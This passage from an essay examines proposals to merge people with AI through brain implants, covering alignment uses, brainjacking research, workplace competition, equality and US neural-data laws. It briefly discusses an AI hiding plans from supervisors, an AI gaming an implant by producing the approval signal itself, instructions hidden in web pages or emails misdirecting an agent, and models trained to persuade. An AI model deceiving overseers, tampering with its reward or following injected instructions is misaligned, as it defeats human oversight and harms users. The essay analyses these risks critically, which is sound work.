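There is a more promising argument, which is that implants could help people build an aligned AI in the first place. The ways that niplav describes include these:

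- An AI shows someone possible outcomes, an implant measures how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI aims for the outcomes that score highest.
- Someone follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and spots plans that it is trying to hide.
- People with implants do the long-term planning themselves and leave only short-term tasks to the AI.
- Better recordings teach neuroscientists how the brain represents what people value.

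People can't write down all their values, and a brain recording might contain some of what they leave out. But it would mostly capture reactions, which can differ from what a person would choose after thinking. Social media feeds, for example, learn from what holds people's attention, and Altman says they learned to addict him. An AI that could measure pleasure directly might learn to please people even more effectively without doing them any more good.

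If the implant could also stimulate the brain, the AI could score well more easily by producing the signal of approval itself. Engineers could prevent this by building a device that only reads brain signals. They would still need to know which signals to read, and niplav cites research suggesting the brain may not store values in a single place.

Following an AI's reasoning would help people control it, and they might understand it better if they could think faster or hold more ideas in mind at once. But an implant would improve a supervisor only by a fixed multiple. If it made the supervisor twice as good, the benefit would be gone once the AI became twice as capable. A temporary lead could still be worth having if researchers used it to find a permanent way to keep AI under control. The people making AI more powerful could buy the same implants, however, so safety researchers would have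 to get them first.

After weighing all this, niplav raised an estimate of the value of implant research by a factor of about 1.5, but still thought studying the inner workings of AI models was a better use of effort. That seems about right. There is a respectable case for using implants to study some volunteers' brains, but it doesn't support everyone merging with AI.

### Hacking and persuasion

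A device that can send signals into a brain might send the wrong ones. Security researchers have studied this risk since the 2000s, mostly on medical devices in laboratories. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues used radio equipment to read the data on a commercial heart defibrillator, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues found that a commercial nerve and brain stimulator accepted wireless commands without checking who had sent them. Laurie Pycroft and colleagues had already named the danger "brainjacking" and argued that an attacker who changed a stimulator's settings might cause pain, impair movement or alter a patient's emotions.

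Devices that only read the brain have weaknesses too. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed images such as bank cards and numbers to people wearing cheap headsets, and their software guessed private facts about the wearers somewhat better than chance. In 2021 Xiao Zhang and colleagues found that tiny changes to a brain recording could make a spelling system produce letters an attacker had chosen.

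No criminal attack on a patient's brain implant seems to have come to light. Attackers have easier targets, and many of the weaknesses have known remedies. Tyler Schroder and colleagues recommended in 2025 that makers encrypt the data, verify every change to the software and keep network connections to a minimum. The last recommendation would be hard to follow in a merger, which depends on a constant connection to a large AI model. An attacker might not need to tamper with the implant. If the user's thoughts go to an AI agent that also reads web pages and emails, instructions hidden in a page or email could misdirect the agent.

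Buterin replies that a security-minded open-source movement, rather than closed companies, should lead the work. Outsiders could then inspect the code for weaknesses and for anything that served the maker at the user's expense. This is a good idea, but open code also needs people with the time and skill to check it.

None of these remedies protects people from an AI they have deliberately let in. As niplav argues, evolution has probably given people some resistance to manipulation through speech, because their ancestors constantly faced it, but it did not prepare the brain for a direct attack on its neurons. A device that only reads brain activity would avoid this danger, though the AI could still learn a great deal about how to influence its user.

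It could then use that knowledge in ordinary conversation. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI might also change people's minds by accident, a possibility raised in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

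Supporters of merging can fairly say that people who refuse implants will face the same persuasive chatbots. An implant would still make the problem worse, because a chatbot has to judge from someone's words whether an argument is working, whereas an AI that read the brain could see the reaction before the person replied and try another argument.

### The price of staying in the loop

Even if the link is secure and the AI means well, people might give up control because exercising it is slow and dull. When OpenAI's coding tool gained a setting that let agents work without asking permission at each step, Sam Altman was sure he would never use it. "I lasted a few hours", he said, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*. He gave in because the requests annoyed him, not because he was competing with anyone.

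Competition also pushes people to give the machine more of the decisions, because the person approving them is the slowest part of the system, and whoever delegates more gets ahead. An agent that takes 1,000 steps and waits ten seconds for approval of each one waits nearly three hours in total. A direct link that cuts each approval to one second reduces the total to 17 minutes, but a second is hardly enough to read a step, let alone judge it. A rival who lets the agent work without approval avoids the wait entirely.

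In her account of 2027, Bashkansky imagines making coffee with the headband on and briefly thinking about lunch with a job candidate. The AI infers that an up-to-date chart would be useful for the conversation and sets another agent to work on it. She presents this as an attractive, human-in-the-loop future, but although the AI responded to her brain activity, she never decided to have the chart updated. This is harmless for a chart, but it would matter more if the AI acted the same way on a thought about a rival or a large sum of money.

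Kurzweil once admitted that the human share would shrink. A 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, quoted by a commenter on niplav's analysis, cites his 2001 view that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades. The survey also reports the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's argument that the electronic part of such a hybrid would come to dwarf the biological part, leaving the whole hardly different from a pure AI. Sotala had suggested reducing this problem by building extensions that copy the brain's own architecture and grow into it gradually. People extended this way might keep their values, but they might also lose to competitors who used stranger and more efficient designs.

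Buterin's experience with Ethereum suggests how much effort it would take to resist. Its developers didn't want any one program to run more than half of the network, and over time they brought the leading program's share down from above 70 per cent to below 45. He stresses that this took deliberate, coordinated effort and that the market didn't do it by itself. Keeping people involved in AI's decisions would take at least as much effort, among companies and governments that trust each other far less than Ethereum's developers do.

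The best reply is to change what competitors are rewarded for. In January 2025 Buterin proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does, and creating a way to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware, Coinlive reports. Liability would make it expensive to skip a check that would have prevented a disaster. Rules could also require human approval only for steps that are hard to undo, which would leave people enough time to consider each one. These measures are sensible, and they would work just as well if people did not merge with AI.

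### Which people would be in control?

Altman and Buterin write about keeping "us" or "humanity" in control, but a merge could give control to one person or company and not to everyone else.

For the person with the implant, control means being able to understand what the AI proposes, refuse the proposal and switch the AI off. Engineers can test whether a device allows this, and could build one that does.

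The company that runs the link would have a different kind of power. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes future AI that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". When a signal is unclear, such software has to guess what the user wants, and whoever trains it influences the guess. If someone vaguely thought about dinner, the software might steer them to a restaurant that had paid the company. The user would have trouble noticing, because the suggestion would feel like their own intention. OpenAI has not announced any plan to do this.

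Open-source software and a right to choose which AI model the device connects to would both reduce the company's power. Laws could also help. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which supports merging as something people will probably have to accept to keep up with AI, calls for stronger protection of brain data and asks what a search warrant should mean once that data exists. A government that could demand the recordings would have a kind of power over merged people that no government has ever had over anyone.

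Humanity as a whole could lose control of AI even if every merged person kept it. The first people to gain much greater intelligence would probably be a small group, and niplav worries that they might become "drunk with power". Torres doubts that wealthy technologists would let the rest of the world join them. If they did not, Altman's problem would arise again between merged and unmerged people, since both groups would want to be in charge.

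Buterin answers that some people already have AI tools that others lack, and that an independent superintelligence would be worse for everyone than a few enhanced humans. Enhanced humans would at least begin with human feelings and ties to other people. But many rulers have had both and still treated their subjects terribly. If AI also means that rulers no longer need their subjects' work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people who had not merged would have little to bargain with.

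Altman ended his 2017 essay by calling for worldwide coordination, and warned that it doesn't happen quickly. An agreement on sharing the technology would have to settle who gets the link, who may run it and who can shut it down before the first group to merge became powerful enough to ignore the agreement.

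## Could people refuse to merge?

Transhumanists rarely propose forcing anyone to merge with a machine. Many defend "morphological freedom", which Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, describes as the right to modify one's body or refuse modification. In 2001 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist, derived this freedom from the right to one's own body. On this view, a woman may choose to have an implant, and nobody may give her one against her will. This is a strong argument against banning implants for adults who understand the risks. But morphological freedom protects people only from force, and they can lose the choice in other ways.

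In *Why humans should merge with AI*, a talk at the TED 2026 conference, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted that most people would give in. He said that people whose colleagues get brain chips first will hold out for a while, as people did with smartphones, but not forever. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to a Politico article reposted on SoylentNews. He had in mind an implant that makes healthy people better at their work, which no existing device does.

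### Why people who object might give in

Some benefits are worth having whatever other people do. Someone who sleeps better after an operation gains just as much if the neighbours have the operation too. Other benefits depend on rank, so one person gains only if somebody else loses.

Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a bonus of $10,000. If both or neither have an implant, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one has an implant, that person has a 90 per cent chance. The implant costs $3,000, including a sum for the risk and unpleasantness of surgery. The table shows what each can expect on average.

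| Who has an implant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Only Ben | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Both | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Ana is $1,000 better off with an implant whether or not Ben gets one, and the same is true for Ben. So both get one, and each ends up $3,000 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If Ana refuses an implant, she can expect $5,000 before Ben gets his and only $1,000 afterward. But this drop doesn't explain why she would hold out at first and give in later, since she gains $1,000 by getting an implant in either case. For her to change her mind, the pressure to get an implant has to grow as more people get one, which can happen in a larger group.

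Imagine a firm of ten people that dismisses its worst performer every year. If people with implants always outperform those without, the risk falls entirely on the people who refuse:

| People without an implant | Risk of dismissal for each of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

Someone who would accept surgery only to avoid a risk of 30 per cent or more refuses until seven colleagues have implants. Once all ten people have one, each faces a 10 per cent risk again, so nobody is safer than at the start. But the process starts only if someone will have surgery to avoid a 10 per cent risk, so it never starts if everyone in the firm is as reluctant as the person in this example.

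Both examples assume that an implant changes only who wins. In a 2003 article, Nick Bostrom distinguished enhancements like extra height, which mostly help people at others' expense, from those like better health or intelligence, which can benefit everyone. If an implant also raised Ana's and Ben's output by $4,000 each and they kept the money, both would end up with $6,000 and be glad of the change. But someone who would need $9,000 to put up with the surgery would refuse it, and her expected income would still fall from $5,000 to $1,000 while her colleagues prospered.

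Phoenix's comparison with smartphones is weaker than his reasoning about competition. People can put a phone away, unlike an implant, and they bought one partly to call friends who already had one. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 78 per cent of Americans said they wouldn't want a chip in their brain to process information faster. They may change their minds, as Phoenix expects, but the implant would first have to offer healthy workers something they couldn't get by typing to an AI.

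Competition can also start before a person is old enough to choose. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to wait to have children until something like Neuralink's implant can augment their intelligence. Morphological freedom gives little guidance here, because a small child can neither consent nor refuse.

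### Rules that let people hold out

People in a prisoner's dilemma do better if they can all agree to abstain. A clean athlete, for example, benefits from a doping ban as long as testers catch rivals who dope. An implant would be much easier to detect than most drugs. But a sport has one governing body, while workers compete across many firms and countries. A ban would also block any real increase in what people can do.

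Lawmakers have started with a simpler problem, employers who demand implants. Since June 2026, employers in Washington State may not ask, require or coerce workers to have a microchip implanted under the skin, according to LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026). Workers can sue employers who break the law. Fortune (2026) lists 13 other states with laws against compulsory chips and traces the concern to Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company that in 2017 offered employees chips the size of a grain of rice.

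These laws would do little for Ana, because nobody orders her to have an implant. Her employer pays the bonus to whoever sells more. Washington's law also exempts medical devices, so a worker who got an implant for a health condition could keep any advantage it brought. To protect people like Ana, a law would have to limit what employers may reward, and it is hard to see how a firm could ignore that one salesperson sells twice as much as another.

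### Would people still be equals?

In 2004 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama named transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea, and wrote that it might harm equality first. He argued that equal rights rest on a belief that all people share an essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people changed that essence, they might claim greater rights than the people they left behind. His question "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" also anticipated Phoenix's prediction.

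Bostrom answered critics like Fukuyama in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He pointed out that "dignity" can mean the basic respect owed equally to everyone, or a nobility that some people have more of than others. He thought enhanced people could have both kinds without taking either from anyone else. People who read, write and live in cities might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they haven't lost their moral status. Societies also contain people of very different abilities, and have given rights to more of these people over time. Bostrom wanted to extend rights to all who need them, "be they male or female, black or white, flesh or silicon".

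Bostrom is right that rights don't have to depend on ability. Slaves had the same human essence as their owners, and it did not protect them. But Fukuyama was also predicting how the enhanced would behave, and the history Bostrom cites is less reassuring about that. Excluded groups often won rights by striking, rebelling or making themselves too useful to ignore, and people without implants might not be able to do any of these.

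Philosophers have also asked whether enhanced people could have a higher moral status than ordinary people. In 2009 Allen Buchanan argued that anyone who can reason about right and wrong has passed the threshold for full moral status, and that reasoning better doesn't raise it further. Nicholas Agar, who proposed the wager about uploading, replied in 2013 that nobody can rule out a higher status. Beings with that status might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people in an emergency, much as people now sacrifice animals in medical research. Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create them. His argument is speculative, but it doesn't depend on the enhanced beings being cruel or mistaken about their status.

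Agar's other objection, in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), was that very large improvements would cut people off from experiences they value as humans, though he accepted moderate ones. Part of an activity's value lies in doing it, and greater powers can remove that part while improving the result. For example, a climber who could jump to the top of a mountain would see the view but miss the experience of climbing.

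Bostrom replies to this kind of worry that unenhanced people can't judge what they have never experienced, any more than a chimpanzee can judge philosophy. That is a fair reason to let curious people try enhancement, but it gives a contented climber no reason to try it. If Phoenix is right, the climber might have to anyway, because her job would require abilities that spoil her weekend climbing.

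### Who would get the chance?

Torres applies the argument about equality to an extreme case, uploaded people. They would have no bodies, would not age, and could copy memories and personality traits to one another until the boundaries between individuals blurred. Torres concludes that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans", and that the very rich would keep the opportunity to upload for themselves.

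Blurring the line between individuals is a more serious problem than whether uploads count as a species. Biologists often define species by who can breed with whom, which doesn't apply to software, and on Bostrom's view a being's rights don't depend on its species. But votes, property and criminal responsibility all assume that people can be counted and told apart. If an upload could make a thousand copies of itself before an election, unmodified voters would lose influence even if everyone had equal rights.

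Thomas argues more broadly that advanced capitalism would undermine values that transhumanists themselves profess, such as inclusivity, plurality and constant questioning. Companies would collect data to steer what people think, competition would push everyone towards the same enhancements, and both would reduce people to instruments. He also notes that leaving enhancement to individual choice conveniently makes people responsible for what happens to them if they refuse. In an article for The Conversation, he adds that developing transhumanism in anything like today's unequal world would probably make inequality much worse.

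Some transhumanists partly agree. Thomas describes a "techno-progressive" wing, represented by the sociologist James Hughes, that wants the benefits to reach everyone. Its members can point out that phones were once luxuries for the rich, and that a government could subsidise implants as many health systems subsidise cochlear implants. On this view, Thomas's objection is a reason to change who pays for enhancement and who profits from it, but it doesn't show that enhancement is bad in itself.

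Wider access would make refusing harder. If the government paid for the implants in the firm of ten people, poorer workers could afford them, but the last person to refuse would face a 100 per cent risk of dismissal sooner. Torres fears that most people won't get the chance to merge, while Phoenix expects that most won't be able to decline. A subsidy deals with the first problem but worsens the second, so a government that wanted people to have a real choice would also have to protect the incomes of those who refused.

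### Disabled people's views

Disabled people have far more experience of implants than anyone else, and they disagree about enhancement. Many Deaf people regard themselves as members of a community with its own language, not as patients. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision to approve cochlear implants for children, though in 2000 it accepted them as one option among several. Its members had a practical reason for concern, because as more children receive implants, fewer may learn to sign, and interpreters and schools that teach in sign language may become harder to find. Refusing an implant would then become harder, even though nobody was competing for pay.

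In a survey of disabled activists published in 2004, Harlan Hahn and Todd Belt found that those who valued disability as part of who they were tended to reject the idea of a cure. Activists may not represent disabled people in general. In another survey that year, Kim Anderson asked 681 people with spinal cord injuries which ability they most wanted to regain, and almost half of those with quadriplegia chose the use of their arms and hands. These results are compatible, since a person can want to use their hands again without wanting other people to treat their body as a mistake.

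The philosopher Ashley Shew, who is an amputee, uses the word "technoableism" for the belief that technology should eliminate disability. The writer Jillian Weise, who has a computerised prosthetic leg, mocks non-disabled people who call themselves cyborgs as "tryborgs". Both object to outsiders deciding what disabled people need. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, joked in 2024 that he practically had an "aimbot" (cheating software that aims for a player) in his head, and that gamers like him might need their own league.

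Morphological freedom suits all of them because it includes both Arbaugh's right to an implant and a Deaf person's right to go without one, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the Deaf person's interpreter.

### Who can read neural data?

Employers can monitor workers' brains without implants. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that track the alertness of truck drivers and miners, and a Chinese power company that has reportedly sent workers home after sensors in their hats gave a warning.

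Most laws on neural data regulate who may collect it, what they may do with it and when they must delete it, but contain little about who owns it. Chile passed the first such law in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require legal protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Voters have since rejected two proposals for a new constitution, so the amendment still stands.

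The first major test involved Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. He bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and found that he couldn't export his own recordings, which the company kept on its servers, without a paid licence. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that its research used only anonymised data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data, holding that research use required his specific consent. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Rulings in Chile bind only the parties, so other users would have to bring their own cases, but companies now know how the court is likely to decide.

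In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on neurotechnology. The standard is a recommendation, so governments can ignore it. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity.

In the United States, the states have moved faster than Congress. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five with neural data laws in July 2026, and Delaware has since become the sixth:

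- Colorado's law has applied since August 2024. It covers neural data only if someone uses the data, or intends to, for identification, as Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains.
- California's has applied since January 2025 and includes signals from the peripheral nerves, which link the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. It leaves out anything inferred from other kinds of data.
- Montana's took effect in October 2025, after only one legislator in the two final votes opposed it. Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, notes that it explicitly mentions "mental augmentation", meaning the use of neurotechnology to improve thought or behaviour.
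- Connecticut's has applied since July 2026 and covers only the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord.
- Vermont passed two laws in 2026. Its consumer privacy law reaches start-ups with data on as few as 3,000 people, but again covers only the central nervous system, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). In the other, the Vermont Legislature (2026) recognised rights to freedom of thought and to change one's decision about neurotechnology.
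- Delaware's governor signed its law in September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Companies will need people to opt in before processing their neural data, as Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* reports.

According to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance*, a California law taking effect in January 2027 will also bar employers from using AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or predict emotions, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The law exempts some aircraft and defence work. National Law Review's *California’s New Workplace Surveillance Law* interprets the ban as covering devices that measure tiredness, so some drivers may lose useful warnings as well as intrusive ones.

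No US federal law deals specifically with neural data. Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, and that it can't regulate medical devices. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would order the FTC to study neural data and report within a year, but would not itself restrict companies. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* still listed the bill in committee in mid-2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that a different federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would stop states from strengthening their own privacy laws.

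### Does brain data need its own rules?

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told Politico that data about what people think and feel is the most intimate kind, and that lawmakers might agree on rules for it even while they disagree about privacy in general. Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that neural data can't really reveal private thoughts currently, and that other data can already reveal whatever it shows. She would prefer any new law to cover inferences about mental states from every source, including watches and sleep trackers.

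The evidence from implants mostly supports Wexler's view about thoughts. Kunz's decoder could pick up silent counting, which no watch could do, but it failed with freer thoughts. Consumer headsets also record much weaker signals than implants do.

*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) helps settle the dispute by distinguishing the threat of decoding thoughts from that of inferring a trait or a health risk from brain data. The second can wrong a person even if nobody reads their thoughts. Hannah Galvin's epilepsy implant, for example, revealed seizures that her doctors had missed. An insurer or employer would have wanted to know about them, and her phone could hardly have shown them. So Wexler goes too far if she means that neural data reveals nothing new.

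Ienca recommends different rules for the two threats. A speech decoder should work only when its user shows an intention to communicate, as with the keyword lock, while companies that infer traits should have to do so only for a stated and proportionate purpose. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, agrees with Farahany that the law should protect neural data. He also agrees with Wexler that this is far from enough, because companies can infer so much about the mind from other data. He criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nerves. Under Connecticut's wording, for example, a wristband that reads signals at the wrist might escape the rules that apply to a headband.

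California's workplace law already combines the two approaches by restricting both neural data and predictions of emotion from any source. That seems the better model, because a worker who doesn't want her boss to know she is miserable has little reason to care whether he found out from her brain waves or her face.

### Who owns the link?

Privacy laws restrict what a company may learn from an implant, but they don't require it to keep the implant working. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting its retinal implants, which had given more than 350 blind people a crude form of sight. Some of them were left with devices that nobody would repair. A patient had earlier lost an implant she wanted to keep when NeuroVista failed.

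A financially healthy company could exploit the same dependence. Once Ana and Ben both have implants, losing hers would cut Ana's chance of the bonus from 50 to 10 per cent, an expected loss of $4,000. The company could charge her almost that much to keep the link running, and charge Ben the same, although both would have been better off if neither had bought an implant. Torres asks a similar question about uploads, who would depend for their existence on whoever owns the computers they run on.

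Vermont's right to change one's decision about neurotechnology would let Ana leave, but she would still lose the $4,000. The law would protect her better if it required makers to publish how their implants communicate, so that a competitor could take over the service, and to set aside money for repairs or removal before selling any.
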